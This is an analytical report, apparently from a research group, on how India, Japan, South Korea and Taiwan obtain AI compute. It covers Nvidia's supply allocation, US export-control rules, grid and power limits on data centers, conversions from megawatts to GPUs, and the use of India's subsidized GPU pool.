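A government can't get around the shortage by buying the components itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025 and about 80 to 85% of CoWoS packaging capacity. Nvidia alone took more than three-quarters of the HBM by the end of the year. A country that wants advanced GPUs in large numbers therefore depends on how Nvidia allocates them.

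Nvidia doesn't publish its rules for allocating supply, but a decision from March 2026 gives some idea of them. When regulatory uncertainty held up sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from that chip to Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had confirmed orders, according to CNAS. Much of what the four countries have announced is less firm than those orders. Naver's part of the Korean agreement rests on a memorandum of understanding, and Yotta had not yet ordered its 95,000 GPUs in late August.

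Governments that budget yearly are also at a disadvantage because they can't easily reserve chips three years ahead. CNAS notes that long contracts tie up so much logic and memory production that additional capacity may not be available at any price. Japan's plan to spend more than a third of Noetra's money in the first year makes more sense given these constraints.

The four countries are also small customers. Five American companies plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. South Korea's second purchase cost about $1.4 billion, equal to 0.2% of that amount. Nvidia can easily fill or postpone an order of this size.

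Buyers can be outbid in the rental market too. CNAS cites a Silicon Data index in which the hourly price of a B200 rose from about $4.40 in January 2026 to more than $5.04 in mid-March. India's tender set the hourly price at ₹323, less than $4. An Indian provider pays the world price for a B200 but earns much less than the world rent if it offers the chip through the government's portal, so it has good reason to offer its next chips elsewhere.

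So far the shortage seems to have raised prices for these countries more than it has delayed deliveries. South Korea chose the suppliers for its second purchase in June 2026 and had probably received most of the B300s by November. Orders for 2027 may be harder to fill because they include more Rubins, which need capacity on TSMC's most crowded production lines. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and SK hynix's chief executive has said it could continue until 2030.

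### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among the 18 favored partners listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), and they faced no national cap. India was neither a favored partner nor a restricted country. Countries in neither group faced a limit on the number of chips they could receive, as Linklaters' *From Chips to AI Models* explains.

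Customers could still have placed small orders without a license. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the allowance at roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs per customer per year. Yotta would have needed more than two years' allowance for the 4,096 H100s that Sarvam uses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply (BIS, 2025), but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it, so many accounts date the rescission to May 2025. But the rule stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed it through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in the interim about which parts of the rule were still valid.

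Under the new rule, sellers need a license to ship advanced AI chips to about 45 countries. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) lists these as the members of US country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and, with exceptions, the United Arab Emirates. India, Japan and South Korea are in none of the D groups, and Taiwan is only in D:3, which covers chemical and biological items (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*). Sellers therefore don't need a license just because they are shipping to one of these four countries. India, the only one of the four capped under the 2025 rule, is now treated the same as the others.

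The new rule does affect the four countries through a second requirement, which depends on who uses the chips. Sellers need a license if they know that a foreign data center provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a chip's speed in trillion operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so 758 H100s exceed the limit. By the same formula, 334 B200s or fewer than 90 Rubins would also exceed it. Sites that share work over a network count together. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

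This matters most for India, which plans to let the providers in its subsidized pool sell computing time abroad. NDTV's *Can China Build Its AI Future Without Nvidia?* suggests that India could gain business as companies reconsider their use of data centers in Southeast Asia. That business will probably have to come from non-Chinese customers, because the limit on Chinese use applies in India too. But India has an advantage over Malaysia as a location. The Indian company AM Intelligence, which plans to install 20,000 Nvidia GPUs across the two countries, now needs a license for those in Malaysia but normally not for those in India.

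The rule also creates work for data centers with no Chinese customers. Nvidia and the server makers have to find out who a data center's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. This should be manageable for ABCI, where a public institute deals with the users, but harder for a cloud company that rents to thousands of businesses.

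The favorable treatment may not last. The commerce secretary can add countries to the license list, and BIS has threatened new license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at an American think tank, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Washington may later want to look at markets the rule doesn't yet cover.

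### Two scares in Seoul

South Korea had an early reminder of its dependence on American decisions in November 2025, within days of announcing the 260,000-GPU agreement. Speaking of the most advanced chips, US President Donald Trump told CBS that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States." Park (2025) reported in *Trump's Blackwell sales threat cloud Nvidia's GPU push in Korea* that Samsung's shares fell 5.6% on the Tuesday after the interview, and that SK hynix and Hyundai shares fell almost as much.

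Prime Minister Kim Min-seok told a parliamentary committee that Nvidia would deliver the chips as agreed, though perhaps not all of them would be Blackwells, according to KBS World (2025). He pointed out that Nvidia had shipped chips to the United Arab Emirates the day after Trump's remarks. The first of the government's own GPUs reached South Korea about a month later.

The second scare came when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after reports of a relationship with a former executive of a data center company that US authorities were investigating on suspicion of diverting chips to China. South Korea's science ministry and National AI Strategy Committee each held an emergency meeting the next day, according to Asia Today's *South Korea reviews AI ties after Nvidia CEO's departure*. Nvidia confirmed the 260,000 GPUs the same day. It reinstated Huang on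 November 23, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

Officials said that South Korea's agreements were with the company, not with Huang, but that may offer only limited reassurance. Infobae's *Corea del Sur dijo que Nvidia mantendrá el envío de 260.000 chips* (2026) cites a Korea Times report that Huang had relied more on verbal commitments than on formal contracts, and Elon Musk wrote that many of Huang's supply deals were handshake agreements. Neither the government nor Nvidia has specified which Korean deals are verbal, if any. Huang was also close to the heads of Samsung and SK and often met Korean executives over informal dinners, according to Mint's *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit over China spy scandal could hurt*.

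Other evidence suggests that the relationship would have survived without Huang. Nvidia had paid ₩1.34 trillion (about $1 billion) for 4.13% of Naver on November 6, giving it a financial interest in the agreement's largest buyer. A new chief executive would also have had little reason to turn away paying customers. Huang's absence would more likely have delayed new projects, since interim management might have been slow to approve them.

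Huang was gone for only 11 days, too short for a change in allocation to show up in deliveries. Delivery of the government's remaining GPUs, due by early 2027, will be a better test. Trump's remark pointed to the greater danger, because the US government could stop shipments even if Nvidia wanted to continue them.

### Nvidia's 92% and the domestic chips

The National AI Strategy Committee concluded that South Korea's AI infrastructure should not depend on how one company is managed, and proposed using more Korean-made chips. The market research firm Counterpoint measured how common this dependence is by surveying more than 80 countries other than the United States and China. It found about 170 national language models in 55 of them. Developers used Nvidia chips for 92.4% of these models, AMD chips for 4.1% and chips from the American company Cerebras for 1.7%, according to *NVIDIA Dominates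 the Sovereign AI Infrastructure Market as Well* (Han, 2026).

林 (2026), in *ソブリンAIにおけるNVIDIAの92％シェア分析と各国の独自LLM基盤整備に向けた選択肢*, says the shares refer to chips used for training. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 172 models, of which 159 used Nvidia, 7 AMD, 3 Cerebras and 3 something else. If Counterpoint counted this way, a small university model counts as much as one trained on thousands of GPUs, so the 92.4% isn't Nvidia's share of computing power.

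Few of the projects that don't use Nvidia chips use domestic ones instead. The Korean company Motif trained a model with 102 billion parameters on AMD chips, and India's state research center C-DAC is working with Cerebras. AMD and Cerebras give buyers another supplier to bargain with, but both are American, so the risk from US policy remains.

The clearest example of training on a domestic chip is Japan's Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the Fujitsu processors in the Fugaku supercomputer. SB Intuitions' largest models have about 35 times as many parameters, and SoftBank built its clusters for them with Nvidia chips. Preferred Networks has designed its own AI processors, MN-Core, but has also invested in Noetra, which chose Nvidia's Rubin.

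The Korean startups Rebellions and FuriosaAI focus on inference. Rebellions is working with SK Telecom to run Korean models. India is furthest from having its own AI chip. Its best-known projects based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, are general-purpose processors such as SHAKTI and VEGA, which can't replace GPUs for training AI models.

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many chips from any of these projects are in use for AI. South Korea's government counts its Nvidia GPUs almost to the unit, so the lack of comparable figures for Korean chips suggests few are in use yet.

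Inference is a sensible place for a new chipmaker to start, because low power use and a low cost per answer matter more there than performance in a huge cluster. Training is a harder market to enter. Engineers have spent years adapting their training tools to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and a publicly funded project that must deliver a model on time has little reason to risk an untried chip.

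Domestic inference chips could also reduce the harm from a cutoff of foreign supply. Lee Jin-ho, an engineering professor at Seoul National University, warns in Segye Ilbo that South Korea would face "digital paralysis" if foreign suppliers stopped their services. His warning is a strong argument against relying on foreign AI services but a weaker one against buying foreign chips, because GPUs already in Korean data centers would keep working if Nvidia stopped selling new ones. Domestic chips would mainly help the country keep adding computing capacity after a cutoff.

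A domestic chip comparable in speed to Nvidia's would probably still need the same scarce memory and a factory that uses American technology. The November US export rule requires such factories to get a license for advanced AI chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized." Companies based in any of the four countries can qualify as authorized. India meets the condition because, as Wiggin and Dana report, the United States added it to the favored country groups A:1 and A:5. Nvidia and South Korea are also working to link Korean chips to Nvidia's platform, which would make those chips easier to adopt but keep Nvidia at the center of the system.

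### Does making the parts bring better supply?

South Korea has more bargaining power than most buyers because Nvidia can't make its GPUs without HBM. Segye Ilbo credits the country's memory industry with making it a partner that the heads of large American technology companies visit. Nvidia's record pledge and its later promise of top priority are consistent with this. Some investors see the GPUs and the memory as parts of one relationship. After the pledge, an analyst at KB Securities expected Samsung's cooperation with Nvidia to extend to next-generation memory.

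South Korea may have received a larger pledge from Nvidia because it makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Nvidia also pledged up to 120,000 GPUs to the United Kingdom, which doesn't make HBM. There is no good evidence that making memory has brought South Korea faster deliveries or lower prices. Samsung and SK hynix earned money from the high memory prices that made the South Korean government's second purchase more expensive.

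Using memory as a threat would also be very costly for South Korea. Semiconductors made up almost half of its exports in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain*. In a report described in the article, the Bank of Korea treats the boom as a vulnerability because a cut in investment by American technology companies would hit the whole Korean economy. Korean memory makers depend on Nvidia's large purchases about as much as Nvidia depends on their memory.

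Taiwan's importance to the chip industry has probably helped it get favorable treatment under US regulations, but the benefits to its data centers are harder to see. The November rule lists Taiwan separately as a place whose chip designers can qualify as authorized, even though it isn't in group A:1 or A:5, and the 2025 rule put it among the favored partners. TSMC holds back some production capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple, but it hasn't used its position to reserve chips for Taiwan.

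Taiwan's known stock of AI chips is small, but this doesn't show that Nvidia has treated it badly. NCHC's budget is limited, and Taiwan may not have ordered many GPUs. Nvidia doesn't depend on Japan for memory or logic, yet Japan was on the same favored list in 2025, and SoftBank alone has more known computing power than all of Taiwan. For these countries, government and company spending on GPUs seems to matter more than which parts of a GPU they make.

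## Electricity, sites and foreign investment

Besides money and export licenses, a compute buildout needs buildings with enough electricity to run the GPUs. In parts of all four countries, getting that electricity now takes longer than getting the chips. The largest users will probably be private data centers, many of them built for American companies.

Owners usually announce a data center's power and not its chips, so estimating the number of GPUs means converting megawatts.

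### From megawatts to GPUs

Less than half of a data center's electricity reaches its GPUs. Epoch AI estimates the rest with three ratios for a site at peak load:

- A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and internal links.
- All the computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, because of network switches and management computers.
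- The whole site draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment, mainly because of cooling and electrical losses.

Multiplying these factors gives 2.44 watts of site power for every watt the GPUs use. The table applies this ratio to the power ratings in MUFG's *Chart of the Day 5 7 AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). The B200 and B300 ratings are for the versions used in large racks.

| Chip | Power per GPU | Site power per GPU | GPUs per 100 megawatts | H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts |
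|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.7 kW | 58,500 | 59,000 |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 2.9 kW | 34,200 | 86,000 |
| B300 | 1,400 W | 3.4 kW | 29,300 | 74,000 |
| Rubin | 2,300 W | 5.6 kW | 17,800 | 158,000 |

SK and Amazon are building a data center in Ulsan, on South Korea's southeast coast. It will have 103 megawatts of capacity and about 60,000 GPUs, according to KBS World's *Tập đoàn SK hợp tác với Amazon xây dựng trung tâm dữ liệu* (2025).

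103 megawatts ÷ 1.4 = 73.6 megawatts for computing equipment

73.6 megawatts ÷ 1.14 = 64.5 megawatts for servers

64.5 megawatts ÷ 1.53 = 42.2 megawatts for GPUs

42.2 megawatts ÷ 700 watts ≈ 60,000 H100s

The match suggests that SK based its figure on chips like the H100. But the site will not reach full power until February 2029, when nobody is likely to install H100s. The same power would run about 30,000 B300s or 18,000 Rubins. The Rubins would have 2.7 times the computing power of 60,000 H100s, so the announced GPU count is probably too high and the implied computing power too low.

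A common estimate of 2 kilowatts per chip works for Hopper chips but not for newer generations. At that rate, Foxconn's 5-megawatt cluster in Taiwan would hold 2,500 B300s. Epoch AI's ratios give about 1,500, or 2,000 if the 5 megawatts excludes cooling. Using these lower counts would reduce the estimate of Taiwan's known stock by roughly 1,000 to 2,500 H100-equivalents.

A site's power figure gives only an upper limit on its number of GPUs. Owners often announce the power of the finished site and then buy chips in stages over several years. Some of the electricity may also go to storage and ordinary cloud servers. Electricity bills would not establish the number of GPUs either, because a chip's rating is its maximum draw, and Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically consume 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

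The ceiling depends on the cooling. A 40-megawatt data center under construction in Pohang, north of Ulsan, should draw only 1.25 watts in total for each watt its computing equipment uses, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai E&C races to build Korea's 1st AI-dedicated data center* (2026). At that ratio, each Rubin would take 5.0 kilowatts, close to the 5.1 kilowatts in Noetra's plan, and the Pohang site could run about 8,000.

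### India: power, water and a tax holiday

India had about 1.5 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in 2025 and could have 10 gigawatts by 2030, according to ABP Live. They would then use about 57 terawatt-hours a year, which implies an average load of 65% of capacity. That demand would equal about 3% of the roughly 1,800 terawatt-hours India now generates each year. Supplying individual sites may be harder, because each needs a strong grid connection and steady power at night, when solar panels produce nothing.

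India's Economic Survey acknowledges that electricity, water and finance could hold back AI infrastructure. Water matters because many data centers cool their equipment by evaporation, and cities such as Chennai have run short of water in dry years. Coastal sites can use desalinated seawater instead. Evaporative cooling takes up to about 2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, and desalination needs 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 liters, so desalination adds less than 1% to a site's electricity use. Inland sites must either use scarce fresh water or use more electricity for dry cooling.

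India has tried to attract foreign operators with a tax holiday, which Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman announced in the February 2026 budget. Until 2047, a foreign company that sells cloud services worldwide from data centers in India will pay no Indian tax on that income, but it must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Abhishek Singh, then head of the IndiaAI Mission, told The Indian Express that the aim was to make India "the inferencing capital for the world." The subsidized GPU pool has a different aim: it is meant to make computing cheaper for Indian users.

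Reliance is building one of the largest private AI sites at Jamnagar, on the coast of Gujarat. Mathur reported in *Reliance's AI strategy bets on compute, power and connectivity at scale* (June 2026) that the first 120 megawatts should open by the end of the year. Reliance was then starting up Nvidia GB300 GPUs that it described as equal to more than 75,000 H100s "on an AI inference basis." It said the first phase could later grow to more than 200,000.

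Those figures probably don't use the standard 8-bit measure, by which 200,000 H100-equivalents would take about 79,000 GB300 GPUs and 270 megawatts, more than twice the announced power. If Reliance compared the GB300's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, each GB300 would count as about 7.6 H100s. The initial fleet would then be about 10,000 GPUs, and the full phase would be about 26,000 GPUs and need 90 megawatts. At 8 bits, those fleets would equal roughly 25,000 and 67,000 H100s. Even the lower estimate for the full phase, 67,000 H100s, probably exceeds the computing power of the whole subsidized pool.

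Reliance calls this site a "sovereign AI backbone" for India, but it is also building a 168-megawatt data center in Jamnagar for Meta, an American company. Meta will lease capacity there, and the building should be ready by mid-2028. The companies said in a joint statement, quoted in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), that it will serve Meta's global infrastructure. It will run on renewable energy and be cooled with desalinated seawater. If Meta filled it with Rubins, it could hold about 30,000.

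Three other American companies have announced larger sums:

| Company | Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | $15 billion over five years | AI hub of about a gigawatt at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | $17.5 billion over four years | cloud and AI infrastructure, training |
| Amazon | December 2025 | $35 billion by 2030 | all its Indian businesses |

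Amazon, Google and Microsoft have pledged a total of $67.5 billion, the figure ABP Live gives for their AI and cloud investment in India. The amount for data centers is lower because Amazon's pledge also covers its shopping and delivery businesses there. Google and Microsoft alone have pledged about 26 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget of roughly $1.25 billion.

Google's $15 billion may not be enough to build out its whole Visakhapatnam site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $30 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At that price, $15 billion would pay for half a gigawatt. Google designs its own AI chips, so its costs may be lower and the site may contain few GPUs. The chips for the site are at the pledged stage.

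### South Korea: too many sites near Seoul

South Korea's most immediate problem is that developers want to build where the grid is already full. By September 2025, the state power company KEPCO had assessed applications for 318 data centers and found that it could not supply 149 of them (장, 김 and 김, 2026, *국가전력망 새 길 뚫어야 ‘AI 3강’ 혁신의 문 열린다*). It turned down 134 of 210 (64%) in the capital region, including all 18 in Incheon, and 15 of 108 (14%) in the rest of the country.

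Data centers that move south can still be denied a connection. KEPCO rejected five of the six applications in North Jeolla, the southwestern province where Hyundai plans its large data center. The southwest has plenty of wind and solar power but too few lines to carry it. A 620-kilometer transmission project along the west coast should ease the shortage of lines by 2030. A state bank's research institute expects the region to have 58.5 gigawatts of surplus renewable power in 2036 if the lines to Seoul are delayed. Data centers in the region could use some of that surplus, but they would need batteries or other power plants when wind and solar output is low.

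On November 16, 2026, the South Korean government turned its trial assessments into permanent rules. Yulchon's *Enactment Of The Operating Rules For Power System Impact Assessments* (2026) explains that a project using at least 10 megawatts in the designated areas receives up to 55 points for its effect on the grid and up to 45 for other factors such as local jobs. Its location can add or subtract another 15. A data center needs 75 points around Seoul and 70 elsewhere. A project fails regardless of its score if it would push any part of the grid to its full rated load in normal operation.

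The five-point difference in the pass mark is small, so the location points will probably do more to move projects out of the capital region. The rules also apply to projects that had not received a decision by November 16, and some developers will have to start again. That month the government also introduced exemptions and faster approval for AI data centers outside the region, according to Telecompaper's *Korea tightens power grid rules for Seoul data centres, eases regional development*.

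### The 8.4-gigawatt plan

In June 2026 South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented a plan to build 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2029 and another 10 gigawatts by 2035. The first stage will cost ₩550 trillion (roughly $360 billion), and most of the sites will be outside the capital region, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry vows $650 bil. investment in AI data centers* (2026). SK is supposed to build 5 of the 8.4 gigawatts, the energy and construction group GS 2.4, and Naver 1. The companies will use their own money and outside investment, according to 박 (2026), in *정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차*.

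The full 18.4 gigawatts equals 18% of South Korea's record electricity demand of about 104 gigawatts. Together with new chip factories, the AI data centers would need nearly 40 gigawatts, a quarter of the country's installed generating capacity, according to The Korea Times' *Demand and costs must also be considered for megaprojects* (2026). In August a government assessment put peak demand in 2040 at 158 to 165 gigawatts, about 27 gigawatts above a forecast made four months earlier. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ambition faces power crunch* (2026) notes that this estimate includes only part of the data centers' demand, because nobody knows how many companies will build them.

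GS's share already looks late. The company began construction in Donghae, on the east coast, on November 28, 2026. The first phase of 1.2 gigawatts should be fully running in 2029, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export growth* (2026). Unless the second phase also opens in 2029, the three companies can have at most 7.2 of the 8.4 gigawatts by the end of that year.

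Even the first phase is uncertain. GS chose Donghae because the region generates a lot of electricity, but Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) reports that GS has named neither a power supply nor any tenants. Only 100 megawatts are due in 2028. The reported investment of ₩15 trillion, about $11 billion, is less than a third of what 1.2 gigawatts would cost, chips included, at Epoch AI's price. GS is probably paying for buildings and electrical equipment and expecting tenants to bring the GPUs.

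SK has made more progress in Ulsan. About 900 people were working on the site when President Lee Jae Myung visited on November 21, and he warned of a shortage of specialized construction workers, according to The News' *'Speed is vital' in global AI race, South Korea's Lee says* (2026). The first 40 megawatts should open in late 2027. The location is attractive because an SK company runs a large gas-fired power plant nearby.

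SK wants to add nearly 900 megawatts in Ulsan, which would bring the total there to 1 gigawatt, a fifth of SK's share of the 2029 plan. It eventually wants to build up to 15 gigawatts across South Korea. Its chairman, Chey Tae-won, said in September that talks with global technology companies were moving quickly, but he also worried about making huge investments without much return, according to The Korea Times' *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (2026).

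Smaller sites can open sooner. The builder of the Pohang data center expects to finish it in 16.5 months by assembling factory-made concrete parts, which cuts work on the structure from about a year to two months. The developer, Neo AI Cloud, plans to rent out GPUs there from the second half of 2027. Samsung SDS should complete its 60-megawatt center in Gumi by the end of 2028 and can later double the center's power, according to *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026). By Epoch AI's ratios, 60 megawatts would power about 18,000 B300s or 11,000 Rubins.

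OpenAI's Korean data centers show how quickly such plans can slip. OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK in October 2025, and construction of two 20-megawatt sites, in South Jeolla and Pohang, was to start in March 2026 (공, *오픈AI, 삼성전자·SK하이닉스와 협력 가속화…한국 데이터센터 3월 착공*). In September, Kim Kyung-hoon, OpenAI's head in Korea, said the project was taking longer than expected. Kim said the technology had changed so fast that OpenAI now needed a somewhat different kind of data center than it had imagined a year earlier (안 2026, *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"*).

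### The San Francisco agreements

Korean and American companies announced further data center projects at a summit in San Francisco on July 24, 2026. Presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom said they would total about 5 gigawatts and 2 million GPUs, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea, US tech giants set sights on $950 billion in chip partnerships*.

| Partners | Data center capacity | Terms |
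|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom and Nvidia | up to 2 gigawatts | priority access to Rubin systems |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | about 1 gigawatt | Anthropic may later want 2 or 3 |
| SK Telecom and Amazon | "gigawatt-scale" | extends the Ulsan partnership to other regions |
| Naver, Nvidia and the investment firm Brookfield | "gigawatt-scale" | $1 billion from Nvidia, up to $9 billion from Brookfield |

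Most of this capacity is probably already in the June plan, so adding the two would count it twice. The agreements involve SK and Naver, which had already promised 6 gigawatts between them. *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력* (서, 2026) also presents SK's deals as a continuation of its 5-gigawatt plan. The summit added possible customers and investors.

The 2 million GPUs may be a different kind of double count. At Pohang's efficiency, 5 gigawatts would run about 1 million Rubins. Each Rubin contains two large pieces of silicon, so Kim's figure fits if someone counted each piece as a GPU, as Jensen Huang did with Blackwell.

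None of this yet obliges anyone to build 5 gigawatts. SK's partnership with Nvidia, for example, rests on letters of intent, according to Evertiq's *SK Group, Nvidia expand partnership across AI factories, memory* (2026), though the companies plan to open a first site in 2027. Naver's $10 billion would pay for about a third of a gigawatt of capacity, including chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lee that fast regulatory approval would be crucial, so the new grid rules are an early test of the plan.

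### Japan: long waits near Tokyo and Osaka

Most of Japan's data centers are around Tokyo and Osaka, close to their customers. Undersea cables from the American west coast also arrive in Tokyo, and much of their data continues on to the rest of Asia, as Asia Today explains. The grid has not kept up with demand, and in the most crowded areas, such as Inzai, east of Tokyo, a large new data center can wait up to ten years for a connection. New substations and lines take years to build, and some developers reserve power before they know whether they will use it, which lengthens the queue for everyone else.

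It is difficult to bring in more electricity from other regions because eastern and western Japan use different frequencies and have limited equipment for converting between them. The government therefore wants new data centers to go where power is available. SoftBank's site in Hokkaido follows this approach, while its site in Sakai reuses a factory, which usually comes with a strong grid connection. Distance from users matters little for training, since a model can train for weeks without contact with them. Operators of services that must respond within a fraction of a second have more reason to pay for a site near Tokyo.

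American cloud companies were investing heavily in Japan before the current GPU programs grew large. In January 2024 Amazon said it would spend ¥2.26 trillion on its Japanese cloud business by 2027. Microsoft promised $2.9 billion over two years that April, and Oracle promised more than $8 billion over ten. Amazon's sum is about 20 times METI's cloud awards in 2024 and more than twice the five-year target for Noetra. It covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and none of the three companies gave a number of GPUs in its announcement, so these investments' share of Japan's AI computing power is unknown.

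Japan plans to put another €175 billion into AI data centers under a public and private investment program that runs to 2040. At Epoch AI's figure for the price per gigawatt, that would buy 6 to 7 gigawatts, about a third of what South Korea wants to build by 2035.

### Taiwan: a 5-megawatt limit in the north

Taiwan has the tightest restriction of the four. In 2024 the state power company, Taipower, stopped approving data centers of more than 5 megawatts in Taoyuan and the areas north of it, including Taipei. Five megawatts would run about 1,700 B200s or 900 Rubins. Companies can still run models for users in the north but can't build a large new training cluster there.

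The limit reflects a shortage of both electricity and power lines. Northern Taiwan uses more electricity than it generates, which is one reason NCHC and Foxconn have put their new sites in the south. The island imports nearly all its fuel and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Its chip factories need more electricity every year, so AI data centers compete for electricity with the industry that makes AI chips, which is far more important to the economy.

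Even in the south, the 450 megawatts of AI centers that officials expect by 2029 would run only about 80,000 Rubins. Amazon opened a group of cloud data centers in Taiwan in June 2025 and plans to spend more than $5 billion there over 15 years, far less than it plans to spend in India and Japan.

### Private sites and public programs

The table estimates how much computing power the private sites with published power figures could hold. It assumes Rubins except at Reliance's own site.

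| Site | Builder | Main user | Megawatts | Possible GPUs | H100-equivalents | Stage of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamnagar, first phase | Reliance | Reliance and its customers | 120 | 26,000 | 67,000 | first GPUs arriving in June 2026 |
| Jamnagar, leased building | Reliance | Meta | 168 | 30,000 | 265,000 | pledged, building due by mid-2028 |
| Ulsan | SK and Amazon | cloud customers | 103 | 18,000 | 162,000 | pledged, 2027 to 2029 |
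| Pohang | Neo AI Cloud | cloud customers | 40 | 8,000 | 71,000 | pledged, late 2027 |
| South Jeolla and Pohang | OpenAI with Samsung and SK | OpenAI | 40 | 7,000 | 63,000 | pledged, no date |
| Donghae, first phase | GS | no tenant named | 1,200 | 214,000 | 1,900,000 | pledged, 2028 to 2029 |

The smallest of these projects would match or exceed a national program. Neo AI Cloud's Pohang data center could have more computing power than both of the South Korean government's GPU purchases, which together equal about 61,000 H100s. Meta's building in Jamnagar could have several times the computing power of India's subsidized pool. Noetra's data center, with 242,000 H100-equivalents, is the only public project on a similar scale, and its chips are also only pledged.

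The public programs are already running. South Korea's first 13,136 GPUs and around 25,000 in India's pool were in service before any site in the table had reported reaching full power. Some of the private sites will open late or half empty, and a fall in demand for AI would first affect projects without tenants, such as Donghae. But Ulsan, Pohang and Meta's building could fall well short of their maximum capacity and still provide more computing power than the public programs in their countries have today.

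Much of the new capacity will serve foreign companies' own products or their customers. Meta's building is designed for this. About 2 of the 5 gigawatts in the San Francisco agreements are for Anthropic and Amazon. India's tax holiday also rewards sales to customers abroad. ABP Live cites experts who fear that India could end up merely hosting foreign AI systems unless it develops its own chips and secures enough power and water.

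That fear is reasonable for sites like Meta's, but less so for cloud data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that the location of a cloud data center does not necessarily determine who uses it. A Korean startup should be able to rent GPUs from Amazon in Ulsan once the site opens in late 2027, and an Indian one can already rent them in Virginia. Local chips still reduce delays and let users keep data in the country. OpenAI, for instance, is talking to several Korean companies about processing Korean users' requests in Korea.

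Foreign-owned sites don't give a government a say over who gets the chips when they are scarce. Where the grid is full, they can also make its own programs harder to expand, because power promised to Meta or Amazon is no longer available for a public cluster. In return for a grid connection, governments could ask for benefits such as a share of the computing time for local researchers. Taiwan got a quarter of Nvidia's Taipei-1 in this way, but South Korea's new grid rules award points for taxes and jobs, not for access to GPUs.

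## How much of the public computing power is used, and for which models

By August 2026 the Indian government had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours of subsidized computing for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The 38,231 GPUs in the official pool could supply that in ten days:

9,318,000 GPU-hours ÷ 38,231 GPUs ≈ 244 hours

Spread over a year, the same hours would keep about 1,060 GPUs busy, less than 3% of India's subsidized pool. The total is almost certainly incomplete, so actual use is probably higher.

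### What the 9.3 million hours leave out

Sarvam's allotment alone is larger. According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*, the company got its 4,096 H100s for six months, which comes to 17.9 million GPU-hours. The GPUs arrived in stages, and the last 2,592 were due by July 10, 2025, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. Those 2,592 alone would supply 11.4 million GPU-hours in six months.

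The subsidy figures support the same conclusion. IndiaAI's portal showed ₹440 crore of subsidies in November 2025, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science, and ₹1,326 crore by May 2026. The table shows how many GPU-hours this money would pay for under different assumptions.

| What the state pays per hour | ₹440 crore (November 2025) | ₹1,326 crore (May 2026) |
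|---|---|---|
| 40% of an H100 (₹61) | 72 million hours | 217 million hours |
| All of an H100 (₹153) | 29 million hours | 87 million hours |
| All of a B200 (₹323) | 14 million hours | 41 million hours |

Every result is above 9.3 million GPU-hours. If the May subsidies covered only 9.3 million, the state would be paying more than ₹1,400 per GPU-hour, over four times the full hourly price of a B200. Storage and other services may account for some of the money, but they could hardly explain a gap that large.

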